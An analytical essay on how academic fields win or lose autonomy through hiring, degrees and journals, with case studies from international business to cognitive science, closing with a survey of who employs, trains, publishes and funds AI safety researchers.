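These arrangements affect who enters the field. A doctoral student who could specialise in either marketing or international business will see many more jobs advertised in marketing. If she takes one and keeps doing international research, she may spend two years collecting data in several countries while colleagues doing domestic research publish faster, and her department may not understand why she is slower. Dau and colleagues describe these as disincentives, which would reduce the supply of specialists even if nobody wanted international business to disappear.

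The decline has not been uniform, however. Kwok, Grosse and colleagues found in *The 2020 AIB Curriculum Survey* that separate departments and joint arrangements with a centre had become more common since the earlier surveys, the last of which was twenty years before. The field's main journal is on two of the lists that business schools use to identify top journals, and 69 percent of the schools surveyed counted it as a top journal. International business still has an association, a strong journal and some departments, but it mostly lacks control over academic posts. "Absorbed" therefore describes its position in the typical business school better than its position everywhere.

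### Could absorption have been a success?

Hambrick and Chen remark that international business may have served its purpose by changing business schools. If its founders wanted every business student to learn that companies operate across borders, they may not have needed a permanent department, and the field's absorption may not have been a failure.

Whether this is right depends on what the founders wanted. In his 1984 presidential address to the Academy of International Business, Robert Hawkins assessed the field against three objectives: education, research and influence on policy. Changing what business schools teach would meet only the education objective, and only if students learned as much as they would have from specialists.

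In the 2020 survey, students knew more about international business by graduation at schools that offered more separate courses in it. The number of other courses with some international content had no significant effect. Dau and colleagues suggest that teachers in other subjects vary in how much they know about international matters. If the finding is sound, the subject can spread through a curriculum without students learning much of it.

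But this is a comparison between schools, not an experiment, and schools with many separate courses may attract students who already care about working abroad. The Academy of International Business was one of the associations behind the survey, and its board commissioned the article by Dau and colleagues from a "Uniqueness Task Force". Such a group was unlikely to conclude that the field was no longer necessary. The finding may still be right, but someone without a stake in the answer should repeat the study.

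Dau and colleagues say that work with explicit international content makes up a very small percentage of what the top 20 academic journals publish, which casts some doubt on the idea that other fields have fully taken over the subject. Simon Collinson argued in the Academy of International Business magazine that international business scholars had little influence on the policy debates shaping the world, at a time when Britain had voted to leave the European Union and the United States was withdrawing from trade agreements.

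Absorption also makes it harder to replace people who study international business as a whole. A finance professor interested in exchange rates will train finance students, some of whom may share that interest. She has no particular reason to train anyone who understands how finance, law and culture interact when a company opens a factory abroad. In 2017 Jean Boddewyn and Daniel Rottig asked which doctoral programmes still trained international business specialists and whether the graduates found jobs, and they wanted accrediting bodies to find out. The number of university centres for international business supported by the American government had also fallen, from 32 to 17.

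The suggestion that international business succeeded by changing business schools is therefore plausible for teaching, where its topics did spread, but doubtful for research and policy. Even for teaching, nobody can observe what schools would have taught if the separate departments had survived.

### Social issues in management

Social issues in management kept its own community without gaining much control over posts. Hambrick and Chen cite it as an unsuccessful case and say its division had 7 percent of the Academy of Management's members. The division's *Social Issues in Management (SIM) Division Three-Year Review* (2025) reports 1,979 of the Academy's 19,813 members in July 2024, or about 10 percent.

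That share overstates the division's size, because many people belong to several divisions. The Academy's 26 divisions and interest groups have about 46,000 memberships in total, more than two per member. The social issues division has about 4 percent of those memberships, and it received about 5 percent of the papers submitted to the 2024 annual meeting. It is still slightly larger than the international management division, so we can't judge from size alone which subject is closer to being a field.

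The topics of social issues in management (SIM) have also spread. Waddock and Lee (2020), in *The Sustainability and Popularity Paradoxes of SIM Scholarship*, found that scholars across management now study the SIM division's core questions, although it is poorly connected with their divisions. *Social Issues in Management as a Distinct Field* (2019) criticizes outsiders who write about corporate responsibility for pointing to gaps in the research without dealing properly with the existing literature. We would expect this from Abbott's account of disciplines.

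### How good is the evidence?

Barry Mitnick made the most direct criticism of the model in *The Distinction of Fields* (2019). He argues that the model describes the "condensation and promulgation" of a field, roughly how scattered scholars come together and spread their ideas, but can't show whether a field exists. He also finds errors in its assessment of social issues in management.

Mitnick prefers to start from Whitley's idea of a field as a reputational work organisation, from which he draws eleven features. He applies them to three areas within social issues (corporate social responsibility, stakeholder theory and corporate political activity) and finds that none qualifies as a field. His verdict on these areas is at least as negative as Hambrick and Chen's on the division. However, *Social Issues in Management as a Distinct Field*, in the same journal issue, concludes that the subject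 is a field with little agreement on theory.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Hambrick and Chen judge field status by whether universities give a group posts and tenure, while Mitnick judges it by whether the group's members run a research community with its own standards. A group could meet either criterion without meeting the other. Mitnick's criticism matters most if someone uses the model as a checklist, because a group can hold conferences and recruit leaders without ever becoming a field.

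A more serious weakness is that Hambrick and Chen drew their propositions from the rise of strategic management, so that case can't also test them. The two comparison cases help, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of ten influences. Both men are also strategy scholars, who knew the history well but were explaining the success of their own field. Each served as president of the Academy of Management, Hambrick before the article and Chen after it.

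The timing counts against the simpler explanation that the 1969 rule made strategic management a field by creating jobs, because schools were still refusing tenure to policy scholars almost a decade later. Teaching demand seems to have been necessary but not sufficient. But the research may also have improved after 1980, which could explain the change as well as better organisation could.

Newer subjects would make a fairer test. Entrepreneurship and technology management each have about 3,500 members in the Academy. Researchers could score such groups on the propositions early on, then see which ones later won posts. They would also need to include groups that disappeared, which are much harder to find because no division, journal or society remains to preserve their history.

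## How much do hiring, degree programmes and journals each matter?

Strategic management gained secure posts, a course that business schools had to teach and its own journal. Because it had all three, we can't tell from its history which ones it needed. Fields with only some of them are more informative. American studies has offered degrees since the 1930s but has few professors of its own. Cognitive science has a society and a journal but few departments. Gender studies has departments, but most of their professors have doctorates in other subjects.

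### Where a field's professors trained

*Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring* (Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore, 2026) found that 37 percent of 107,039 American professors worked in a different field from the one they had trained in. The study sorted the departments that trained them and the departments that hired them into 116 fields. It covered tenured and tenure-track professors at more than 430 doctorate-granting universities between 2011 and 2023.

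That figure depends on how finely one divides academia. With ten broad domains, such as engineering or the humanities, it falls to 17 percent. The figure also leaves out partial moves. Under the study's main definition, a computer scientist hired by a joint department of computer science and biology hasn't changed fields.

Each field has two rates. The import rate is the share of its professors who trained in other fields, and the export rate is the share of the professors it trained who work in other fields. If A(i, j) is the number of professors who trained in field i and work in field j, then for field j:

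- import rate = the sum of A(i, j) over every i except j, divided by the sum of A(i, j) over every i
- export rate = the sum of A(j, i) over every i except j, divided by the sum of A(j, i) over every i

Neither rate includes graduates who never become professors. A field's export rate could therefore be low even if most of its graduates went to work at companies.

| Field | Professors it employs | Professors it trained | Import rate | Export rate |
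|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 2,657 | 2,373 | 14% | 4% |
| Computer science | 4,642 | 4,813 | 28% | 31% |
| Communication | 1,338 | 1,415 | 34% | 37% |
| Information science | 849 | 584 | 70% | 57% |
| Gender studies | 147 | 65 | 84% | 65% |
| Computational biology | 395 | 156 | 88% | 69% |

Computer science and information science overlap in subject matter but differ greatly in these rates. Of the 849 professors in information science, about 594 had trained in other fields. Information science departments had trained 584 professors, about 333 of whom worked in other fields. For every 100 professors it employed, the field took in roughly 31 more than it sent out. In computer science, which is more than five times as large, the two flows nearly cancelled out.

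Fields that export many of their graduates usually import heavily too. The rank correlation between the two rates is 0.88, where 1 would mean the fields came in exactly the same order on both. One might expect a different pattern if heavy exporters simply had too many graduates, since they would then have little reason to import anyone.

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore attribute this to overlap between fields. If two fields study similar things, each can hire the other's graduates, so people move in both directions. Physics and astronomy, for example, train sizeable fractions of each other's professors. Small fields should therefore have higher rates, because more of their work lies near another field. They do, but the correlation with size is only about −0.4. Fields also hire less from each other as their subjects grow less alike. Hiring between two fields falls by 64 percent when the distance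 between their publications increases by one standard deviation.

Hiring between some fields runs mostly one way. Economists take posts in management, finance and public policy, but economics departments hire far fewer people from those fields. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore suggest that such imbalances may reflect a hierarchy, in which one field supplies the basic theory that others apply.

### Most people who change fields keep their topics

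Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore studied whether professors usually change their research topics when a department in another field hires them, as when a computer scientist joins an information science department. They used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each paper, they found the 50 nearest others and recorded the fields of those papers' authors. This let them compare whether a professor's work looked more like that of the field that trained her or the field that hired her, both before and after the move.

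By this measure, 77.5 percent of the people who changed fields kept their topics. The largest group, 42.9 percent, had already been publishing on the hiring field's topics. Another 34.5 percent kept publishing on the topics of the field that trained them. Only 13.1 percent moved towards the hiring field's topics when they were hired, and 6.9 percent moved the other way. The study concludes that such people are often "relabeled rather than retrained".

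Regrouping these numbers by the kind of research people ended up doing helps show who controls a field. About 56 percent of those who changed fields later published research typical of the field that employed them, and about 41 percent published research typical of the field that trained them. If those proportions held in gender studies, roughly a third of its professors would be doing work that looks more like history, sociology or whatever else they studied. The proportions vary between fields, so this is only a rough guide.

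The measure is also crude for people whose work belongs to both fields, since it has to assign each of them to one. It detects which topics people publish on but not what they count as good evidence, and two people who publish on the same topic can disagree completely about that.

### What it means when other fields train a field's staff

A gender studies department that hires a historian can choose which kind of historian it wants, and it has a say in whether she gets tenure. But she trained under history professors, who taught her what a convincing argument looks like, and she probably still reads history journals and knows historians who can write references.

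A shortage of candidates trained in the field explains part of this. Only 65 professors in the data had trained in gender studies, so the field could have filled at most 44 percent of its 147 posts with its own graduates. It filled about 16 percent, because most of the 65 worked elsewhere. Computational biology could have filled at most 39 percent of its posts with its own graduates and filled about 12 percent. Opening more doctoral programmes would not by itself close these fields to outsiders, because many of the new graduates might also leave.

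Yet a doctorate in the right subject seems to help even in fields that import most of their staff. In gender studies, professors with a doctorate in the subject waited 2.9 years on average between their degree and their first tenure-track post, compared with 5.5 years for those with a doctorate in another subject. In computational biology, the figures were 4.7 and 10.0 years. Across all fields, people who changed fields waited 1.8 years longer. Part of the delay arose because they more often held temporary research posts, and some may have used that time to learn the new field.

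Despite the longer wait, researchers who changed fields published 6.3 percent more papers in their first five years in post than comparable colleagues who had stayed in their field. Most of this advantage came from those who changed fields but kept their topics. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore can't tell whether changing fields made people more productive or whether only unusually productive people managed to do it.

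Departments can also be open to an outsider's degree and still prefer familiar research. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025), by Xiang Zheng and colleagues, looks at how many disciplines professors drew on in their doctoral research. Doctoral research became more interdisciplinary in most fields, but the people whom top universities hired were less interdisciplinary than other new professors and more like the existing staff. Mathematics and computing had the least interdisciplinary doctoral research. If other departments follow the leading ones, people from a new field could find it easier to get jobs at universities whose graduates rarely become professors elsewhere.

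### Does importing lead to absorption?

The data describe who held posts over thirteen years but do not measure whether a field gained or lost its separate standing. They therefore do not show that a high import rate means older disciplines are taking a field over.

Importing professors seems unlikely to lead to absorption, because many secure fields hire most of their professors from outside. Genetics imports 87 percent, neuroscience 77 percent and management 71 percent, and management employs more professors than any other business subject in the study. Import and export rates are also highly correlated, so the fields that hire the most outsiders tend to place many of their own people in other departments. This makes the link to absorption even less plausible, because a field can hardly take over its neighbours while being absorbed by them.

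Cause and effect could also run the other way. A new subject has to import its first teachers from other fields, as communications did. The import rate would then reflect the field's youth or small size, and be weak evidence about its prospects.

The sample also includes only fields that have departments. Its 116 fields leave out Black studies, American studies and cognitive science, as well as any field that older disciplines absorbed before 2011. A researcher would need those cases most to tell whether importing is dangerous.

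Jacobs infers from a 2004 government survey of professors that interdisciplinary fields which last and get their own departments gradually stop hiring people trained in other fields. In hybrid and applied fields such as communications, business and engineering, most professors held a degree in the subject they taught, though the share was lower than in the liberal arts disciplines. Professors under fifty were more likely than older ones to hold such a degree, which gives some idea of how hiring changes over time.

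In communication, the newer data suggest that the process may have levelled off. About 66 percent of professors had trained in the field, close to the 2004 figure of nearly 70 percent, but the two studies define the field differently. Under the newer study's broader classification, which combines communication and media studies, 77 percent had trained within the combined area.

Successful fields therefore often close their job markets later on. It is much less clear that doing so made them successful, because Jacobs's comparison also leaves out the interdisciplinary fields that never got departments.

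### American studies: degrees taught by borrowed professors

American studies had a promising start. Its founders thought that English departments neglected American writers and that historians spent too much time on presidents and wars. They wanted to study American culture as a whole. According to *American Studies* (Jacobs, 2013), more than sixty institutions offered a bachelor's degree in the subject by the late 1940s. Harvard, Yale and the University of Pennsylvania had programmes, and the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations provided money. The field gained a journal, *American Quarterly*, in 1949 and an association in 1951.

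Most universities set the subject up as a programme that borrowed professors from English and history. This made sense at first, but most never turned the programme into a department. Some, such as the University of Michigan, did so much later. Elsewhere the programme continued to depend on sympathetic people in other departments, who also had courses to teach there.

The number of programmes was a poor guide to how American studies was doing. It rose from 219 in 1974 to 302 in 1984, while the number of students graduating in the subject fell by almost half, from a peak of 1,844 in 1974 to 967 in 1986. Even at the peak, American studies accounted for only about two in every thousand bachelor's degrees. Jacobs argues that small colleges kept opening programmes because a dean could do so without paying for any new professors. The number of doctoral programmes, which would have trained the field's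 future staff, stayed at about thirty.

American studies' losses were partly due to students leaving the humanities generally. Between 1971 and 1984, degrees in English fell by half and degrees in history by more than 60 percent. But English and history had permanent posts throughout the country, and tenured professors don't immediately lose their jobs when enrolments fall. A programme with no posts of its own lacks that protection if a dean loses interest or the professors who lend it their time retire.

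The field changed its research agenda even though it had few posts. Its early scholars had looked for a single American character in novels and in landmarks such as the Brooklyn Bridge. After the Vietnam War, younger scholars rejected this approach and turned to race, gender and American power abroad. The share of dissertation abstracts in the field that mentioned race or gender rose from 30 percent in 1990 to 62 percent in 2000. The association also flourished, and about 1,200 people presented work at its 2008 meeting.

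But English and history departments were changing in similar ways, which made American studies less distinctive. Jacobs thinks American studies may have encouraged those changes. He also reports that most of the association's presidents over the previous twenty years had their main posts in English or history, the same departments that were taking up the field's subjects.

Jacobs's 2009 discussion of American studies drew criticism from within the humanities. The academic blog Tenured Radical (2009) called his view of the field's complexity "woefully insufficient". That may be a fair criticism of his opinion that much American studies scholarship is as specialised as anything in English or history, which he based largely on dissertations. It doesn't affect his counts of programmes and degrees, or the fact that other departments controlled most of the posts.

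### Black studies: a department can still share its posts

Black studies started with a demand for a department. Students at San Francisco State College went on strike in November 1968, and the college had agreed to create one by the time the strike ended the following March. When Fabio Rojas wrote his history of the field, *From Black Power to Black Studies* (2007), more than a hundred American institutions offered degrees in it, many of them leading research universities. The founders came from a radical political movement, but the programmes that lasted did so largely by adopting ordinary academic standards. The Ford Foundation also tried to influence what kind of programmes universities built.

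Having departments did not settle who would control the standards of African-American studies. Mario Small compared two of them in *Departmental conditions and the emergence of new disciplines* (1999). At Temple University, Molefi Asante built a department around Afrocentricity, the principle that scholars should study African people from an African point of view. The department opened the field's first doctoral programme in 1988. At Harvard, Henry Louis Gates Jr. took over a weak department in 1991 and recruited well-known scholars, many of whom also held posts in established departments.

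Temple's professors presented Black studies as a discipline with its own perspective, while Harvard's presented it as a subject that scholars from several disciplines could study together. Small argued that these definitions differed partly because of local conditions, including whose support each department needed. A department that shares posts with history or English has to hire people whom historians or literary scholars also respect.

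A prominent historian may join a new department if a joint post lets her stay in the history department, and students may take the new subject more seriously because she teaches it. But if the history department also has to approve her tenure, she can't ignore its standards. A graduate trained only in Black studies may then struggle to get a joint post, since the history department may prefer someone with a doctorate in history.

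Comparing Black studies with American studies suggests that degrees are most valuable when they justify faculty posts. Both fields offered degrees. Where a university also created a Black studies department with positions to fill, scholars in the field had at least some say in choosing its professors. An American studies programme that relied on volunteers had to take whoever was available.

### Journals without departments

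Journals are much easier to create than academic posts, because starting one doesn't require a university to promise anyone a salary for thirty years. A directory of periodicals listed 605 active peer-reviewed sociology journals in 2011, half of them started since 1990. Jacobs thinks many of these don't belong to sociology, but his own stricter list still has 120.

Public opinion research shows that a journal and a society can secure little by themselves. Its researchers worked out how to estimate a population's opinions by questioning a representative sample. They founded an American association in 1947 and have a well-known journal, *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Yet Jacobs found no departments, undergraduate majors or doctorates in the subject. Sociologists, political scientists and psychologists continued to study public opinion. The survey methods also helped to create two other fields,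 communications and marketing, which did get departments and large numbers of students.

The founders of cognitive science regarded thinking as a kind of computation and wanted to combine psychology, computer science, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience in a single science of the mind. The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977 and the Cognitive Science Society followed in 1979. The University of California, San Diego, opened a department in the 1980s, but most universities left the subject to programmes and centres that drew on existing departments.

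In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Rafael Núñez, a professor in the San Diego department, and his colleagues asked whether the founders' plan had worked. They looked at which disciplines the journal's authors belonged to and which other journals it exchanged citations with. They also looked at the subjects in which cognitive science professors had taken their doctorates and the courses that undergraduates had to take. An integrated field should draw fairly broadly on its founding disciplines, and its degree programmes should share some common core.

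Núñez and colleagues found that psychologists dominated the journal and that the undergraduate programmes had very little in common. They concluded that cognitive science had never become a coherent field and that psychology had largely absorbed its research.

Several cognitive scientists disagreed in replies in *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Dedre Gentner argued that the field is and should be pluralistic, and Andrea Bender defended the value of its diversity. If they are right, the lack of a common curriculum is a poor test, because cognitive science may be most useful as a meeting place for people who remain linguists or computer scientists. Núñez and colleagues judged the field by its founders' ambition, which its present members need not share.

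Psychology's share of the journal is also hard to interpret without knowing how many psychologists there are. In Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's data, American research universities employ 4,572 professors of psychology and 382 of linguistics, so psychologists would outnumber linguists in the journal even if both were equally interested in it. But the size of the field can't be the whole explanation, because there are slightly more professors of computer science than of psychology. Computer scientists had other places to publish, including their own conferences, and could win jobs and promotion without publishing in *Cognitive Science*.

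The *Strategic Management Journal* probably achieved more because it served people who already had teaching posts and needed publications to keep them. Cognitive science had fewer such people. Most of its authors had to satisfy a psychology or linguistics department first, so they had good reason to write papers those departments would value. A journal can give a field's members somewhere to agree on standards, but it has much less influence if people outside the field decide who is promoted.

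### Which controls can replace one another?

| Field | Control over posts | Teaching | Journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | Strong | Large major and its own doctorates | Yes |
| Strategic management | Strong | Required course within business degrees | Yes |
| Biochemistry | Partial | Widely available degree | Yes |
| American studies | Weak | Small degree programmes | Yes |
| Cognitive science | Weak | Programmes with no agreed core | Yes |
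| Demography | Very weak | A few doctoral programmes | Yes |
| Public opinion research | None | No degrees | Yes |

Every field in the table has journals, so journals can't explain why some of these fields control posts and others don't. They may still be necessary. A university would find it hard to judge candidates in a subject with no publications, and researchers without a journal of their own would depend entirely on editors from older fields. But there is little sign that an excellent journal can make up for having no posts.

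A field seems to need control over at least some posts to be autonomous, though this is partly true by definition. But a field can do a lot without that control. American studies has kept its association and degrees going for over seventy years and has changed its own research agenda in that time. Demographers have done respected work for generations from posts in other departments. Researchers who mainly want their work to continue may therefore need less control over posts than those who want to decide for themselves what good research is.

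Either a popular major, as in communications, or a required course, as in strategic management, can lead a university to pay for professors. A degree that staff from other departments can teach helps a field much less, as in American studies, because the university can enrol students without hiring anyone. Biochemistry falls somewhere between these cases, because chemists and biologists often have a say in who teaches it. Jacobs points out that even the choice of department head can matter when two fields share a department, because a head from the other field may not understand a candidate's achievements or know whom to ask about them.

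A field can rely on people with doctorates from other fields for a long time, perhaps indefinitely. Computational biology and genetics hire most of their professors from elsewhere and still have departments. Abbott's dual institutionalisation, in which departments hire one another's graduates, therefore looks like one way of securing a field, and perhaps not the only one. But fields that import their professors need the right to choose among the outsiders. A department that picks a statistician because she is good at analysing genes is in a stronger position than a programme whose statisticians all answer to a statistics department, although both would have the same import rate.

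All of these comparisons are correlations, and most rest on a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known. Control over hiring, degrees and journals also tends to come at around the same time. A university committed to a new subject may create posts, approve a degree and pay for a journal's office within a few years, and that commitment could be what keeps the subject alive. Student demand could also produce both the degrees and the posts. To separate these influences, researchers would need to follow similar programmes at many universities and compare closures between those that later received their own posts and those that did not. For hiring, they could start with the professors in Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's data and check whether the fields that drew most heavily on other fields for their professors in 2011 had lost more departments by 2023 than other fields of the same size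 and age.

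## Who hires, trains and publishes AI safety researchers?

In September 2025, roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations focused on AI safety, compared with about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work, such as testing AI models or examining how they work internally, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These estimates are based on staff counts at 115 known organisations, mostly taken from their websites. If the technical group has kept growing at its long-run rate of 21 percent a year, it had nearly 800 members by December 2026. That is still small by academic standards, since American research universities alone employ more than 4,600 computer science professors.

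### Employers

Sorting the technical staff by type of employer gives these approximate numbers for 2025:

| Employer | Full-time technical staff | Largest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | 270 | Apart Research, METR, MATS |
| University research groups | 130 | Stanford Center for AI Safety |
| Large AI developers | 90 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Smaller companies | 70 | Goodfire |
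| Governments | 50 | UK AI Security Institute |

Some people at the non-profits aren't researchers. METR and Apollo Research test leading companies' models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) mainly trains newcomers. The figure for the large developers is the least certain, because outsiders can't easily tell which of a company's employees work on safety.

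The university figure is probably too low. It includes ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the centre put the real number at about 18. It also leaves out many groups in China, where AI safety research is based mainly at universities. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

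Counting dedicated safety organisations also misses people who do safety research elsewhere. *Whose Safety?* classed 6.4 percent of the papers accepted at ten AI conferences in 2025, or about 1,300 papers, as safety research. The few hundred people at dedicated organisations are unlikely to have written most of them. Many of the other authors are probably academics and company researchers who also work on other things.

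Governments employ a larger share of the people on the policy side. In 2025 the European AI Office had about 50 and the UK AI Security Institute about 25, not counting its technical staff. The largest non-governmental employer was the Centre for the Governance of AI, with about 40. Some other policy organisations cover much more than safety. The count includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for example, but perhaps only a quarter of them study the risks of very advanced AI.

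AI safety researchers' pay and freedom vary between employers. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure at OpenAI. He thought this would be harder now, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a December 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer. Universities give researchers more freedom to choose their topics but pay far less. The average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

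Professors who study AI safety often hold posts in departments named for other fields. *The Alignment Journal: organization, personnel and scope* describes the people who run a new journal on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads an alignment research group in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Vincent Conitzer is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, Tim Rudner has an appointment in statistics at Toronto, and Andrew Saxe works in a neuroscience unit at University College London.

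A professor's own department normally judges her tenure case first, with letters from outside experts. A computer science department therefore usually decides whether alignment research is good enough for a permanent post. Tenure files are confidential, so it is hard to know how often these departments ask AI safety specialists for letters.

Some members of the journal's boards have two employers or have left a secure post. Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a mathematics professor at Toronto and a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Daniel Murfet gave up the equivalent of a tenured post in mathematics at Melbourne and became head of research at Timaeus, a small AI safety organisation.

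### Fellowships, courses and degrees

A doctoral student may spend six years on research related to AI safety and graduate with a degree in computer science or statistics. Professors in that department decide whether the thesis is good enough. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a very popular topic and that universities had no shortage of students.

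Fellowships are much shorter. MATS pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Its autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks from 28 September, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur's *AI alignment* page. Applications rose about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025, when getting in was almost as hard as getting into Harvard.

Fellows don't receive a degree, but they may leave with a paper and a reference from a well-known mentor. By 2026, MATS was the main organisation behind 48 safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences, slightly more than Google DeepMind's 42. The comparison overstates MATS's relative output, because a fellowship could be credited for a line in a paper's acknowledgments, whereas a company had to lead the paper. Still, many fellows evidently produce work that conference reviewers accept.

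Most of the programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) ask for neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. The map lists only programmes open to people outside the usual academic and company recruitment routes, so it can't show what employers in general require. Some programmes are for people already senior in another job. Anthropic's residency, for example, lasts six weeks to six months and is for established technical leaders, while the M3 fellowship pays experienced security professionals to move into the field.

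Personal knowledge of a candidate can matter as much as a formal qualification, at least in small organisations. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for his new research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier because he had to vet strangers from scratch. This suggests that a fellowship helps partly by letting candidates work with employers' friends. But Dovetail has about five people, and a government institute or large company is likely to recruit more formally.

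Short courses let people try the subject. A student group at MIT ran an eight-week reading group in summer 2026 that required no work between weekly meetings. The curriculum in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) starts with machine learning and then covers how a system's goals can differ from those its designers intended. The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* was a five-day course in October 2025, with guest lecturers from Google DeepMind and the AI institute Mila.

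Between February and May 2026, another group of academics ran a 150-hour programme for 40 people on how to evaluate AI systems. It consisted of 90 hours online, 20 hours of practical courses and 40 hours in person. *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* describes the programme as groundwork for the first MSc in AI evaluation and safety, so the organisers evidently knew of no existing master's degree in the subject.

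Universities already offer named degrees in subjects close to AI safety. The University of Oxford's *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI* introduces a twelve-month master's degree in law, governance and AI, which its politics department and law faculty teach jointly. The University of Leeds launched a master's degree in AI ethics and society in September 2026, drawing on more than ten disciplines. Graduates of either may work in AI policy, but neither degree mainly trains students in technical safety research.

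### Where the research appears and who checks it

AI safety researchers often publish before anyone has formally reviewed their work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when companies keep releasing new models. Machine learning researchers generally share his impatience and post preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) on public servers, so other researchers have often read a conference's main papers by the time it opens.

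Many alignment researchers also post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people interested in rationality, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers review the posts in public comments, sometimes within hours. New members of the Alignment Forum must first earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

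A popular forum post may get more careful criticism than a conference paper, but most posts don't. The founders of the new journal complain in *An Alignment Journal: features and policies* that feedback on the forums is very uneven, and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Universities also treat such review as informal, so experts get little credit for checking someone's argument.

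Company researchers need their employer's approval to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. He thought this affected which projects people started, since they didn't want to spend months on something the company might not release. This is an anonymous account of one company, and other companies may be more or less strict.

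Safety research at the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 6.1 percent in 2025. At the two that had announced their 2026 papers by the time of the count, it was 8.3 percent. The 2025 figure is close to the 6.4 percent that *Whose Safety?* found at ten conferences. This agreement is reassuring, but both counts used language models to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, so they could share some errors.

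The conferences recruit many of their reviewers from the people who submit papers, so an AI safety paper may go to someone who has never worked on the subject. They also publish far more papers on some safety topics than on others. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 were on training models to behave as intended. Only 34 were on scheming and deception, and nine were on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. A count of accepted papers can't show whether control researchers publish mostly elsewhere or have their papers rejected.

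AAAI, a large general AI conference, introduced a separate track for alignment papers at its 2025 meeting. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024, held its first conference, for people who work on safety or ethics, in Paris in February 2025.

Workshops are less formal. FAR.AI, a non-profit, held the *London Alignment Workshop* in March 2026, after earlier meetings in cities including Vienna, New Orleans and Singapore. The London workshop's programme committee came from Google DeepMind, the University of Illinois and two non-profits. Such meetings help researchers exchange ideas, but the journal's founders note that workshops generally have weak quality filters and do not provide the formal publications that academic careers require.

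### A journal that pays its reviewers

The *Alignment Journal* opened to submissions in October 2026, according to its own announcement (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, and the journal also has seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers. The editors usually ask another specialist to manage the review of each paper, and researchers can nominate themselves to review papers that interest them.

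The founders plan to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 a paper. They have published one possible formula:

- $100, plus $20 for each page
- double that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week by which it beats a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a public summary of the review

A reviewer would earn $600 for an adequate report on a 20-page paper written within three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent report written within two weeks and accompanied by a summary. The summary describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses and suggests who should read it, so that readers learn more than that the journal accepted it.

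The founders tried a simpler version of the scheme on the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, promising reviewers up to $500 for a review and its summary. Reviewers sent their initial reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards. The founders had worried that authors would object to the summaries, but there was very little conflict. It is hard to know how much the money helped, because the reviewers also had a conference deadline and had not yet been paid.

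Payment could also create problems. Most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can't accept the money, and outsiders may suspect that researchers are passing charitable donations to their friends. The founders acknowledge both problems and have promised to change or drop the scheme if it works badly.

The journal will publish only some of the kinds of work that conferences accept as AI safety. Its editors want papers whose significance doesn't depend on a particular model, dataset or benchmark. They expect to reject benchmark papers without review, along with capability tests that offer no theoretical advance. They will also reject interpretability papers that only report what researchers found inside a model. Much of the experimental work on current models will therefore still have to appear elsewhere.

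The Alignment Journal is too new to judge by its results. Its website recently listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. One paper examines when a group of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even though none of the reviewers is fully trustworthy. Another surveys methods for controlling AI systems much more capable than people and focuses on the methods' limitations.

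### Who pays

Companies pay for their own safety research, so their staff rarely need grants. Most other researchers depend on donors or governments. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 for work on the transition to very powerful AI. Its grants go to non-profits, universities and individual researchers. At the three main conferences, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments, compared with ten for the next most common charitable funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

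Coefficient Giving and several smaller donors have close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Its early supporters focused largely on causes such as malaria nets, and some became interested in AI risk long before most governments did. These donors also pay for much of the training, including MATS. Transformer describes American federal agencies as having little interest in alignment research.

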